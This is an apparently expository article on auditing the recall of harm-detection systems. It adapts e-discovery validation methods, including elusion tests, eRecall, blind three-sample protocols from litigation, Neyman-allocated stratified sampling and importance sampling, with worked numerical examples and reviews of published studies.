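The direct method takes the random sample of the whole collection described in the first section and enlarges it until it contains enough relevant documents. Levine cites the protocol from *In re Actos*, a product-liability case in which the parties agreed to start with 500 random documents and add more until the sample held at least 385 relevant ones. In the example collection, reaching 385 harmful conversations would take about 48,000 labels. Grossman and Cormack, quoted by the lawyer Ralph Losey in e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”*, call the direct method "statistically sound, but … quite burdensome" when relevant documents are rare.

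Ratio methods estimate the parts of the recall formula separately. The simplest, described by Wei and colleagues, calculates recall from prevalence, and chance alone can push its result above 100%. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole example collection would contain about 24 harmful conversations on average. If it contained only 16, the estimated total of harmful conversations in the collection would be 5,333, and estimated recall would be 112%.

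Herbert Roitblat's eRecall avoids results above 100% by using an elusion sample as well. As Dimm, in *eRecall*, sets it out, the formula is

eRecall = (total relevant − missed relevant) / total relevant

eRecall uses a sample of the whole collection to estimate the total number of harms, and a sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many were missed. With 16 harms in the first sample and 6 in the second, the estimates are 5,333 total and 1,980 missed, so eRecall is 1 − 1,980 / 5,333, or 63%. The result can still be an impossible value. With samples of 500 each, two harms in the first and three in the second would give a recall of about −49%.

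Dimm argues that eRecall needs as many labels as the direct method to reach the same certainty. The table compares the methods on the example collection, using the standard approximation for the error of a ratio.

| Method | Conversations labeled | Typical error in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6,000 from the whole collection | 6.3 points |
| eRecall | 3,000 from the whole collection and 3,000 unflagged | 11.4 points |
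| Elusion sample with flagged harms known | 6,000 unflagged, plus all 10,000 flagged | 5.4 points |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged | 400 flagged and 5,600 unflagged | 5.6 points |

These figures support Dimm and show a larger disadvantage for eRecall than he does. At a recall of 75%, eRecall would need about three times as many labels as the direct method to be equally precise. This is because it uses only the total number of harms in the sample from the whole collection and ignores how many were caught and how many were missed. The disadvantage shrinks as recall approaches 100%, and it matters less if the lawyers have already labeled a random sample for another purpose.

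Treating the total as known also makes the range around a recall estimate too narrow. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a review of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant according to a random sample. The lawyers then find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 from the discards. They calculate a recall of 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%, but this range includes only the error from the sample of discards. If the first sample had consisted of 1,000 documents, 20 of them relevant, the true total could plausibly be from about 6,100 to 15,400.

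Fixing the total also changes how missed documents affect the recall estimate, because each additional missed document then means one fewer found. In the example, an auditor who treated the total of 8,000 harms as known would estimate from the sample of 3,000 that recall is between 46% and 91%. Treating the 6,000 flagged harms as known instead gives a narrower range, 58% to 89%.

Losey proposed that approach in 2015 under the name ei-Recall, short for "elusion interval recall". He takes the number of relevant documents found as a verified count, and calculates an exact binomial range for the number missed:

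lowest recall = found / (found + highest estimate of missed)

highest recall = found / (found + lowest estimate of missed)

He objects to eRecall mainly because it gives a single figure when the uncertainty may be large. He also prefers to sample at the end of a review, since lawyers often change their idea of what is relevant as they work, and labels from an early sample may no longer fit. Both points also apply to harm detection, where a policy team may, between two audits, revise its definition of a harmful conversation.

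Sampling only the discarded documents gets its precision from treating the number of relevant documents already found as known. Losey says the method is more accurate partly because the discard pile is smaller than the whole collection, but this is a weaker argument. The accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on how many relevant documents the sample contains, and removing 10,000 flagged conversations from a million barely shrinks the pile.

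That number can be wrong. Losey limits ei-Recall to projects in which lawyers check the documents they are about to hand over until precision is close to 100%. The example detector has a precision of 60%. An auditor who counted all 10,000 flags as harms would estimate recall at 10,000 / 11,980, or 83%, with a range of 70% to 93%. Checking every flag would correct this but take 10,000 labels, and the table shows that checking a random 400 would do nearly as well. Losey reports that his experiments with several samples were not worth the added complexity, which may be true for a lawyer who has to read every document before handing it over anyway. An operator whose detector raises thousands of false alarms has more reason to use a second sample.

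### Harm that human reviewers dismiss

Grossman and Cormack object to relying on an elusion test mainly because it covers only one of the ways a review can miss relevant documents. The test samples only the documents that nobody read. In a typical review, lawyers also read many documents and decide that they are irrelevant. Any that they wrongly reject are not handed over, and the test does not sample them.

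In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest uses a hypothetical review of five million documents to show how much this can matter.

| Part of the collection | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Lawyers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
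| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Recall appears to be 76% (250,000 / 330,000) with the elusion sample alone, but it is 37% (225,000 / 605,000) with all three samples. Forrest chose a high error rate for his example, in which the lawyers wrongly rejected 40% of the documents in the middle row. Grossman and Cormack suggest perhaps 10% is more typical. At that rate recall would be 59%, still 17 points below the figure from the elusion test.

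Similar gaps have appeared in real reviews. Forrest cites a 2024 study in which Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues examined a review of 169,000 documents. In the instances he lists, an elusion-based method overstated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points; the largest gap was between 91% and 55%. He also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which the elusion sample contained no relevant documents and the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert who labeled a random sample of the full collection, without knowing how the review had classified the documents, put recall at 64%.

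Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and the listed instances may not be typical, but the mechanism is still convincing. The Redgrave researchers point out that their 100% figure applies only to the documents the algorithm discarded, while their 64% figure includes the mistakes of the people who read the rest.

This distinction applies to any platform where moderators review the detector's flags. Suppose moderators wrongly dismiss 10% of the 6,000 flagged harms in the example. The detector's recall is still 75%, but the platform acts on only 5,400 of the 8,000 harms, or 67.5%. An elusion test of the unflagged conversations can't reveal the 600 harms that moderators dismissed. If the auditor treats the moderators' decisions as the truth, the count of flagged harms also omits those 600, and the detector's recall appears lower than it is.

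Each stage of a review misses some relevant documents, and these losses accumulate. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a keyword filter, a classifier and human reviewers each have a recall of 70%, the whole process finds only 34% of the relevant documents. At 85% each, it finds 61%. They propose drawing a separate random sample from each part of the collection, including the parts excluded at any stage, and having one blind reviewer label all the samples.

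Losey, who defends simpler tests, replies that his reviewers check the documents they find more than once. He would even let lawyers exclude from the elusion sample any documents they have read and marked irrelevant, to concentrate on the ones nobody has read. His extra checks make it likely that the count of documents found is right, but they don't rule out mistakes among the documents that lawyers rejected, and excluding those documents would hide such mistakes.

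Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample of the whole collection for most reviews, and separate samples only where there is reason to think some groups differ. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, a company whose review software offers an elusion test, but the single sample they recommend also covers human errors. They acknowledge that it needs many labels when relevant documents are rare.

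In *Is there something I'm missing?*, Roitblat (2020) challenges the importance of recall. He argues that lawyers need the facts of a case rather than every document that mentions them, and that a search can miss some relevant documents and still present every relevant topic. Grossman and Cormack partly agree: they would judge a review by what the missed documents contain as well as by how many there are. They would reject a review that left out an important class of documents, even if its recall were high.

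Roitblat's argument holds for only some uses of harm detection. A team that wants to learn about new kinds of abuse may need just a few examples of each. But if ten users are planning to hurt themselves, finding one of them doesn't make up for missing the other nine.

### Validation samples in court

The best-known order to require samples from every part of a collection came in January 2018, in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation before a federal court in Illinois. Maura Grossman wrote it as special master, an expert whom the court had appointed to help manage the case. According to Forrest, it specified three samples:

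- 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant
- 500 that reviewers had marked irrelevant
- 2,000 that nobody had reviewed

Grossman and Cormack later adapted the order into a model protocol with samples of 400, 400 and 1,600. E-discovery practitioners already used the total, 2,400, more often than any other number, though in Grossman and Cormack's view they did so for the wrong reasons. If a keyword filter removed documents before the classifier ran, the protocol also samples 1,600 of those.

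A lawyer who knows the case goes through the combined sample in random order and labels each document without seeing which group it came from, how earlier reviewers marked it or what score the classifier gave it. The side that conducted the review then multiplies each sample's share of relevant documents by the size of the group it was drawn from, and calculates recall from the totals. It gives the other side a table of every label and any relevant, non-privileged documents that the review missed. The two sides discuss whether the review is complete and go to the court if they can't agree.

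The protocol sets no minimum recall. Grossman and Cormack consider an estimated recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but they don't treat the number as decisive. If the missed documents are numerous and important, the review should continue and the lawyers should repeat the test.

Other courts have followed. Forrest reports that in the *Uber* passenger sexual assault litigation, a federal court in California rejected the company's plan to use only an elusion sample and required the three *Broiler Chicken* samples. In April 2025, a judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation in New Jersey ordered the same process. She was reluctant to impose the opposing side's measures, but found that the defendant had not shown that its own elusion-based plan was reasonable. Practice still varies, and Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2018 decision, *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, that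 described elusion tests as useful, and a 2024 order that required "reasonable steps" to validate a review without specifying them.

### From a lawsuit to live traffic

The basic procedure works for harm detection with little change, but if moderators dismiss some flags, the dismissed conversations need their own sample. An operator's internal audit has no equivalent of the rule that lawyers must give their opponents the labels, and often no outsider can check the work.

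Auditors also have to decide what counts as one item. Levine gives an example to show that removing duplicates can raise the share of relevant documents from 20% to 50%. A platform faces the same choice when thousands of accounts post identical text. If the detector catches all 1,000 copies of one harmful post but misses 100 other harmful posts that are all different, its recall is 91% when every copy counts and about 1% when the copies count as one. Levine also notes that an email thread can count as one document or many. For a chatbot, the unit could be a message or a whole conversation.

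In a lawsuit, the document collection is fixed, so lawyers can finish their search, test it once, and go back for missed documents if the result is poor. An online service receives new conversations every day, so an audit describes only the period from which its sample came. Ahmadia and colleagues say that lawyers may need to validate a language-model classifier again if the model, its prompt or the document population changes substantially. In an online service, any of these may change within weeks. The operator also needs to keep unflagged conversations long enough to sample them, and may discover a missed harm too late to undo it.

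Combining several weeks of samples gives a narrower range but can hide a recent problem. If the operator in the example received a million similar conversations and labeled 3,000 unflagged ones every week, four weeks of labeling would turn up about 24 harmful ones. The range for average recall would be about 67% to 82%, compared with 58% to 89% for one week. But if an update in the fourth week had halved the detector's recall, the average would hide much of the drop.

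Low prevalence is the hardest difference to overcome. Ahmadia and colleagues discuss the extra labels needed when fewer than 10% of documents are relevant, but on a large platform, one item in a thousand or fewer may be harmful. In Forrest's example, the 2,000 unread documents included 40 relevant ones. A sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations from the example collection would contain about 4 harmful ones, and the range for recall would run from 54% to 92%, even with the flagged harms known.

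At a prevalence of 0.01%, an elusion test of ordinary size reveals almost nothing about how much harm the detector misses. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones, and the detector has flagged 75 of them. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would contain no harmful ones about 93% of the time. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 990 missed harms, so recall could be as low as 7%. Supporting a claim of 80% recall would take about 150,000 labels, all of them benign.

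Losey suggests concentrating the sample on documents that are more likely to be relevant and leaving out the lowest-ranked ones. In the example collection, leaving out the lowest score band would remove 800,000 conversations and make each label over four times as likely to find a missed harm. But the auditor would then count that band's 320 missed harms as zero and estimate recall at about 78% instead of the true 75%. Labeling more of the other unflagged conversations would not correct this error.

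## How should labels be divided among score bands?

An auditor doesn't have to choose between labeling the lowest score band heavily and leaving it out. They can sample each band at its own rate, as long as they weight the labels to match. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Before seeing any labels, the auditor sorts the unflagged conversations into bands by score. They then draw a simple random sample from each band, scale each sample up to the size of its band, and add the results:

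estimated missed harm = sum over bands of N × x / n

Here *N* is the number of conversations in the band, *n* is the number of labels and *x* is the number of harmful conversations among them. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is also a sum over bands:

variance = sum over bands of (N² × S² / n) × (1 − n/N)

*S* is the standard deviation of the labels in the band, counting a harmful conversation as 1 and a benign one as 0. For a band with a harm rate of *p*, *S* is √( p (1 − p) ). It is near zero if the band is almost entirely benign and largest if half the band is harmful.

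The factor (1 − n/N) is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the auditor has labeled the whole band. Wei and colleagues mistakenly square it in their variance formula. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to the first power, as above. If the auditor had labeled half of a band, squaring the factor would understate that band's standard error by 29%. The mistake doesn't affect the label counts that Wei and colleagues report, because they drop the factor when calculating them. The calculations below also mostly leave the factor out, because it is close to 1 in the example collection, where the auditor labels at most a few percent of any band.

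### What happens if the score is poor

The estimate is unbiased even if the score is poor at separating harmful conversations from benign ones. The score only determines which band each conversation belongs to. Within each band, a random sample gives the correct rate of harm on average, and the auditor knows the band's exact size. With a poor score, the auditor needs more labels to reach the same precision.

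If the score in the example were useless, all three unflagged bands would have the same harm rate of 0.2%. An auditor who trusted the score and concentrated labels on the highest band would still estimate the correct 2,000 missed harms on average. But with the division of 3,000 labels worked out below, the standard error would be 47% of the true count, compared with 41% for a simple random sample. Dividing the labels equally would raise it to 58%, because the huge lowest band would get only a third of them.

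*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) used stratified sampling on real data to estimate the accuracy of three text and data classifiers. On one dataset, dividing the labels equally among bands made the estimate less precise than random sampling for six of the seven banding methods tested. On another, equal division cut the number of labels needed for an average error of one percentage point from 284 to 118.

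### Neyman allocation

The best division of labels follows from the variance formula. One more label in a band lowers the variance by about N²S² / n². If this reduction is larger in one band than in another, the auditor gains by moving a label to the first band. No move helps once the reduction is the same everywhere, which happens when *n* is proportional to N × S:

labels for a band = total labels × (N × S for that band) / (sum of N × S over all bands)

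This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. With 3,000 labels for the unflagged conversations, it gives:

| Unflagged band | N | S | N × S | Labels | Harmful conversations found, on average | Conversations each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 0.218 | 4,359 | 421 | 21 | 48 |
| Middle scores | 170,000 | 0.063 | 10,730 | 1,035 | 4 | 164 |
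| Lowest scores | 800,000 | 0.020 | 15,997 | 1,544 | 0.6 | 518 |

The standard error of the missed-harm count is the sum of the N × S column divided by the square root of 3,000, or about 568, which is 28% of the 2,000 missed harms. With 3,000 labels, a simple random sample has a relative standard error of 41%. To match the stratified sample, a simple random sample would need about 6,100 labels. If the auditor knows the number of flagged harms, stratifying reduces the typical error in recall from 7.6 percentage points to 5.3.

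Other ways of dividing the same 3,000 labels seem reasonable but do worse:

| Labels divided | Highest | Middle | Lowest | Harmful conversations found, on average | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to band size | 61 | 515 | 2,424 | 6 | 40% |
| In proportion to missed harm | 1,500 | 1,020 | 480 | 79 | 41% |
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 54 | 31% |
| By Neyman allocation | 421 | 1,035 | 1,544 | 26 | 28% |

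An auditor who sends labels where the missed harm is, as in the second row, finds 79 harmful conversations instead of 6, but estimates their total no better than a simple random sample would. Most of the 79 come from the highest band, whose rate was already easy to estimate, while each one found in the lowest band represents 1,667 conversations. When harm is rare, *S* is close to √p, so Neyman allocation is a compromise between the first two rows, with each band's labels proportional to the square root of the product of its size and its missed harm.

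The first row shows why advice from other kinds of evaluation may not transfer. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with labels in proportion to band size, since that needs no guesses about the bands. This works well in their data, where both outcomes are common. Kumar and Raj show that the advantage of proportional allocation over random sampling depends on how far the bands' rates lie from the overall rate. In the example, the bands' rates differ by large factors (5%, 0.4% and 0.04%), but most of the collection is in bands whose rates are within 0.2 percentage points of the overall rate, so the variance falls by only about 2%.

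### The band where the auditor finds nothing

Even with Neyman allocation, the lowest band takes half the labels and usually turns up few or no harmful conversations. The chance that 1,544 conversations from it are all benign is 0.9996 to the power of 1,544, or 54%. If they are all benign, the estimate of recall is typically about 78%, the same as if the auditor had left the band out. With one harmful conversation in the sample, the estimate is about 73%, and with two, about 69%.

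Those estimates are correct on average over many audits, but an auditor sees only one. When the sample from the band contains no harm, the band could still contain up to about 1,550 missed harms by the rule of three, and the interval for recall has to include that possibility. Moving labels out of the band would make a sample with no harm even more likely, but it would not reduce the amount of harm in the band.

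A better score for that band would help more. Suppose a second model rescores the 800,000 conversations, and the 20,000 it ranks highest contain 240 of the 320 missed harms. Treating those 20,000 conversations as a fourth band lowers the relative standard error from 28% to 23%, which would otherwise take about 50% more labels. The second model is more likely to help if it makes different mistakes from the detector, since the detector has already given all of these conversations low scores.

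### Dividing labels between flagged and unflagged items

So far we have assumed that the number of flagged harms is known. If the auditor has to estimate it too, flagged conversations need a share of the labels. They form one or more extra bands, but an error in estimating their harms affects recall differently from an error in the unflagged bands.

Call the number of flagged harms *F*, the number of missed harms *M* and recall *R*, so that R = F / (F + M). Adding one harm to the estimate of *F* raises recall by (1 − R) / (F + M). Adding one to the estimate of *M* lowers recall by R / (F + M). At a recall of 75%, an error of 100 missed harms therefore shifts the result three times as far as an error of 100 flagged harms. The auditor applies these factors to the standard deviations and then uses Neyman allocation as before:

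labels for a flagged band ∝ (1 − R) × N × S

labels for an unflagged band ∝ R × N × S

The 10,000 flagged conversations have a precision of 60% and a standard deviation of 0.49, which gives 0.25 × 4,899, or 1,225. The total for the three unflagged bands is 0.75 × 31,086, or 23,314. Flagged conversations should therefore get about 5% of the labels. The factor *R* is the same for all three unflagged bands, so their shares relative to one another don't change.

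The auditor doesn't know *R* in advance, but a rough guess is enough. The much worse detector from the first section has a recall of 25%. For that detector, the same calculation assigns about 10% of the labels to flagged conversations if the unflagged ones form a single band.

Webber studied how to split labels between retrieved and unretrieved documents by calculating the width of recall intervals for systems of varying quality. He used 5,000 labels on a collection of five million documents, of which the system had retrieved 500,000. Systems with high recall and low precision had the widest intervals and benefited most from putting labels on the unretrieved documents. The split hardly mattered for systems with low recall and high precision. Giving 20% of the labels to retrieved documents and 80% to the rest came reasonably close to the narrowest interval in all cases, but Webber warns that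 this allocation makes precision harder to estimate.

The table applies three splits to the example, with 3,000 labels in total and Neyman allocation among the unflagged bands.

| Flagged : unflagged | Labels | Typical error in recall | Typical error in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 95 | 150 and 2,850 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 : 80 | 600 and 2,400 | 6.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 : 50 | 1,500 and 1,500 | 7.5 points | 1.2 points |

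Moving from 5% to 20% raises the error in recall by 0.4 points and halves the error in precision. Most operators have to report both figures, so Webber's split is the better choice here even though it isn't optimal for recall. An even split raises the recall error much more and reduces the precision error only a little further.

### Tests on news comments and Reddit

Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on the keyword filter from the first section, which had a recall of 33%. Of the comments that the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic. Annotators had already labeled the whole dataset, so the researchers could simulate an audit by hiding the labels and revealing only those for comments an auditor would have sampled. They counted how many labels it took to estimate the 4.1% rate with a relative error of at most 20%, which put the recall estimate between 28.9% and 37.9%.

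To form the bands, the researchers trained separate models to score comments for toxicity. One simply used the words in each comment, and the others, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, were small language models. The researchers then divided the unfiltered comments into eight equal-sized quantile bands and labeled a pilot sample of 50 comments from each to estimate its standard deviation. They used the pilot results to divide the remaining labels among the bands.

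| Scoring model and design | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | 2,247 |
| Word-based model, quantile bands, pilot | 1,242 |
| DistilBERT, quantile bands, pilot | 961 |
| RoBERTa, quantile bands, pilot | 940 |
| Word-based model, ideal bands and allocation | 991 |
| RoBERTa, ideal bands and allocation | 353 |

Wei and colleagues describe the saving as up to half, though with RoBERTa it was 58%. The results in the last two rows are unattainable in practice because those designs use every label in the collection to choose the bands and divide the labels. They show that RoBERTa's scores contained far more useful information than the practical design could use. Using the better model cut the labels by nearly two thirds with ideal bands, but by only a quarter with quantile bands and a pilot. Quantile bands still beat bands of equal score width, and pilot allocation beat equal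 allocation.

A rate of 4.1% is about 20 times the elusion in the example collection. Wei and colleagues also tested rarer harms by counting only comments that nearly all annotators had called toxic. Stratified sampling still saved labels. Larger pilots were more useful, and extra bands did not help, because each band's pilot was then too small to estimate the band's standard deviation.

The same researchers applied the method to real moderation on six Reddit forums in December 2022. They collected up to 100,000 comments from each forum and looked for personal attacks that were still visible. Their RoBERTa model had been trained to recognize attacks on a different forum, r/changemyview. An annotator labeled 50 comments from each of eight score bands, or 400 per forum, at about 600 an hour. They then calculated how many labels a full audit would need.

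| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Labels needed, random | Labels needed, stratified | Saving | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% | 40.7% |
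| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 83.6% |

The savings of 15% to 42% are smaller than in the simulation but still useful for a model trained on another forum. The recall figures are much weaker evidence. Records of removed comments were incomplete, so the researchers assumed that every removal was a personal attack, which makes each figure an upper bound. On r/legaladvice, moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one removal in ten there was an attack, recall would be about 34% instead of 84%. People also made some of the removals, so the figures don't isolate any automated detector's performance.

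The published intervals are also too narrow. For r/legaladvice, Wei and colleagues put the upper bound between 81% and 86%, but a rate of 1.5% in 400 labels means the annotator found only six attacks. According to the table, getting within 20% of the true rate would take 5,027 labels, yet the published interval is within 17% after 400. An ordinary binomial interval for six in 400 would put the upper bound between about 70% and 93%. Stratification might narrow this range somewhat, but not to the five points published.

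### Scores from language models

The scoring models in these studies are dated. RoBERTa was released in 2019, and an operator today could use a much more capable language model to estimate how likely each conversation is to be harmful. More recent studies have tested such scores, though mostly on outcomes far more common than harm on a large platform.

The clearest result for recall comes from the Reserve Bank of Australia's *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to find paragraphs about wages in notes from company interviews. About 7% of paragraphs scored above the threshold. The paper simulated 1,000 audits of 600 labels each, first with random samples and then with 60 labels from each of ten score bands. Both methods gave the correct recall of 95% on average, but sampling by score band reduced the spread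 of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

The paper calls these figures variances, but they match standard deviations. A random sample of 600 would contain about 42 relevant paragraphs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.034 at a recall of 95%. Random sampling would therefore need nearly six times as many labels to be as precise, so the gain is larger than Gray and colleagues state. However, they based the simulation on spot checks in which low-scoring paragraphs were very rarely about wages. The gain would be smaller for a detector with many misses in its lowest bands.

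Their paper also contains a formula for F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, that doesn't work for recall alone. It calculates F1 separately in each band and averages the results, weighted by band size. In the example, recall would be 100% in the flagged band and zero in the others, giving an average of 1%. The auditor has to estimate the number of harms in each band first, then divide the number in the flagged band by the total across all bands. Gray and colleagues probably did this in their calculations, because the simulated averages are so close to the true recall.

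Liu and colleagues tested whether a score can also replace the pilot. If a model gives each item a probability, the auditor can calculate each band's expected standard deviation before anyone labels anything. The test used 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic judge had scored the answers. With 250 labels per system, allocating labels by the judge's probabilities instead of by band size reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems and increased it for six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

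The worst case came from an overconfident judge. One system had a band of answers with scores of almost 1, and the rule cut that band's labels from 25 to five because the scores implied near certainty. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, so the band needed more labels. In harm detection, the corresponding danger is a large band with scores near zero that still contains some harm.

Liu and colleagues found that making the judge's probabilities less extreme before dividing the labels reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, while making them more extreme increased it in 26. An auditor who uses a language model's probabilities should therefore make them less extreme first and keep a minimum number of labels in every band.

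Some judges give a verdict and a confidence instead of a probability of harm. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* forms bands from this confidence, which it derives from the judge's internal probabilities for each verdict. For unflagged items, lower confidence in a "benign" verdict means higher risk, so the least confident verdicts belong in the highest-risk band.

The gain from a different allocation can also be modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two groups of items, one where a language model predicts human ratings well and one where it predicts them poorly. Even when the predictions were much better in one group than in the other, sampling the groups at different rates saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews. The saving is larger in the example collection because the bands differ in size by a factor of 40 and in harm rate by a factor of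 over 100.

Scores can also improve the estimate after labeling, by correcting for a sample whose scores happened to be unusually high or low. Liu and colleagues found that once they had divided the items into ten bands, even the best possible fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bands already captured most of the information in the scores.

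### When a pilot sample finds no harm

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that the auditor doesn't know, so Wei and colleagues use a pilot to estimate them. When harm is rare, a small pilot usually finds none in most bands. The estimated standard deviation in those bands is then zero, and the formula allocates them no further labels. An auditor who followed the formula after a pilot of 50 would estimate no missed harm in the example's lowest band in 98% of audits.

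The usual remedy is to add a small made-up count before calculating the standard deviation. Wei and colleagues add one harmful and one benign item to each band. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which audits the correctness of model outputs using ten pilot items per band, adds half an item to each class. These additions keep every band in the audit, but they can outweigh the data when harm is rare.

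Suppose the auditor labels a pilot sample of 50 conversations from each unflagged band and finds two, zero and zero harmful ones, a typical result. After the auditor adds one harmful and one harmless conversation to each band's count, the lowest band has an estimated harm rate of 1.9%, nearly 50 times its true rate. That band then receives 2,391 of the 3,000 labels, and the relative standard error is 36%, which eliminates more than half of the gain over random sampling. With a pilot of only ten conversations per band, the auditor would find no harm in any band 57% of the time. Every band would then have the same estimated harm rate, and the auditor would divide the labels in proportion to band size.

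A rough guess can do better than such a pilot. If the auditor guessed the rates in the two upper bands correctly but guessed the lowest band's rate four times too high or too low, the relative standard error would rise only from 28% to 30%. Labels from an earlier audit of the same detector are a good basis for the guess, since even outdated rates are likely to be closer than 1.9%. A wrong guess makes the estimate somewhat less precise but can't bias it, provided the auditor fixes the allocation before labeling begins.

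In *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues wanted to estimate how many of 45,820 entries in an electronic edition of the *Federal Register*, the US government's journal, were real documents rather than title pages, indexes and similar material. A simple program sorted the entries into these two groups, and a pilot of ten from each found no mistakes. To decide how many labels each group should get, the researchers combined the pilot results with a distribution describing what they already believed about each group, allowing for mistakes the pilot had missed. They took 15 labels from the smaller group and 185 from the larger.

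All 200 labels agreed with the program. The researchers already knew that the program made mistakes, and they found two when they labeled another 200 entries. Their estimate had been reasonable because they had never assumed that the whole group was free of mistakes just because the sample was. The weakness of their method is that the prior belief also affects the final estimate. It narrowed the interval from 1,244 documents to 919. An outside reader of a recall audit may not share the operator's beliefs, so it is safer to use those beliefs only to divide the labels among score bands.

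A larger pilot or several rounds of labeling can also improve the allocation. Kumar and Raj found that updating the allocation after every 10 or 20 labels reduced the variance by 5% to 18% compared with a single update after the pilot, and made the size of the pilot less important. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating after every label, but warns that very small pilots and delays in receiving labels can still distort the early allocation. It recommends setting a minimum number of labels for each band and reporting how many each band received.

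Using pilot labels both to divide the remaining labels and to compute the final estimate can introduce bias. If the pilot happens to find harm in a low-scoring band, the band gets more labels, and these bring the estimate back down. If the pilot finds none, the band gets few more labels, and the estimate stays at zero. Overestimates are therefore corrected more than underestimates, so on average the estimate of missed harm is too low and the estimate of recall is too high.

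Liu and colleagues measured biases of up to 1.83 percentage points when they pooled pilot and later labels in this way. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. They also tested an unbiased alternative, which counts the pilot items as they are and estimates the rest of the band from the later labels alone. But this gives the pilot labels so little weight that the mean squared error was about 19% higher than with pooling when the allocation didn't change. An auditor who already has a reasonable guess can avoid this choice by skipping the pilot.

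### How many bands to use

Most of the benefit comes from the first few bands. In the example, separating only the 20,000 highest-scoring conversations from the rest reduces the relative standard error from 41% to 32%, and adding the third band reduces it to 28%. Kumar and Raj tried between two and ten bands and found that more bands did not always help. When they used a pilot, six or seven bands tended to work best, because each additional band used up labels before the auditor knew where they were needed.

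When the labeling budget is small, using too many bands can make an estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of 100 labels that divided each of four kinds of task into ten score bands. Of the resulting 40 groups, 30 received only two labels each. Using five bands per task gave a more precise estimate.

Where the auditor draws the boundaries may matter more than the number of bands. Quantile bands worked well at the 4.1% rate in the news comments, but they are less suitable when most of the harm is in a small share of items with the highest scores. Eight equal bands in the example would each contain 123,750 conversations, so the 20,000 highest-scoring ones would share a band with over 100,000 others. If harm is evenly spread within each of the original three unequal bands, the eight equal bands would give a relative standard error of 31%, and the auditor would need about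 19% more labels to match the precision of the original three.

Three to five score bands, narrow at the top and wide at the bottom, are a sensible starting point for an audit of a few thousand labels. An auditor who wants to use finer differences in the scores can instead give each conversation its own selection probability.

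## When is it better to give each item its own chance of selection?

Giving each conversation its own selection probability reduces the number of labels an audit needs when the detector's scores can separate likely from unlikely harms within a score band. An auditor who uses three bands treats all 170,000 conversations in the middle band alike, although those near the top are probably riskier than those near the bottom. With importance sampling, the auditor instead draws riskier conversations more often and weights each label by the inverse of that conversation's selection probability.

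Giving each conversation its own selection probability can be only modestly more efficient than sampling by band. Suppose half of each unflagged band's missed harm is in the highest-scoring tenth of its conversations. With 3,000 labels, the estimated count of missed harms would have a relative standard error of 25% with the best individual probabilities, 28% with three bands and 41% with a simple random sample. Individual probabilities would therefore match the precision of three bands with about a fifth fewer labels. If harm is spread evenly within each band, they don't reduce the number of labels needed.

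### Drawing the sample and weighting the labels

The auditor gives every conversation a selection probability π above zero, scaled so that the probabilities add up to the number of labels in the budget. For each conversation, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and adds the conversation to the sample if the number is below π. The sample size varies slightly from one sample to the next. With a budget of 3,000 labels, it will usually be within about 110 of 3,000.

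The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe keeps the sample size fixed. For each item, it assigns a priority *w*, draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1, and computes −log(U) / w. It then keeps the items with the smallest results. It can do this as items arrive, without holding the whole day's content in memory.

Once people have labeled the sample, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator gives the number of harms:

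estimated harms = sum of 1/π over the harmful items in the sample

If the audit finds three missed harms with selection probabilities of 1/40, 1/150 and 1/500, they represent 40 + 150 + 500 = 690 missed harms. A harmful conversation with a probability of 1/500 adds 500 to the estimate in one audit out of 500 and nothing in the others, so on average it adds exactly one. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the scores are, provided that every harmful conversation has some chance of selection. Recall is the ratio of two such sums:

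estimated recall = (sum of 1/π over sampled flagged harms) / (sum of 1/π over all sampled harms)

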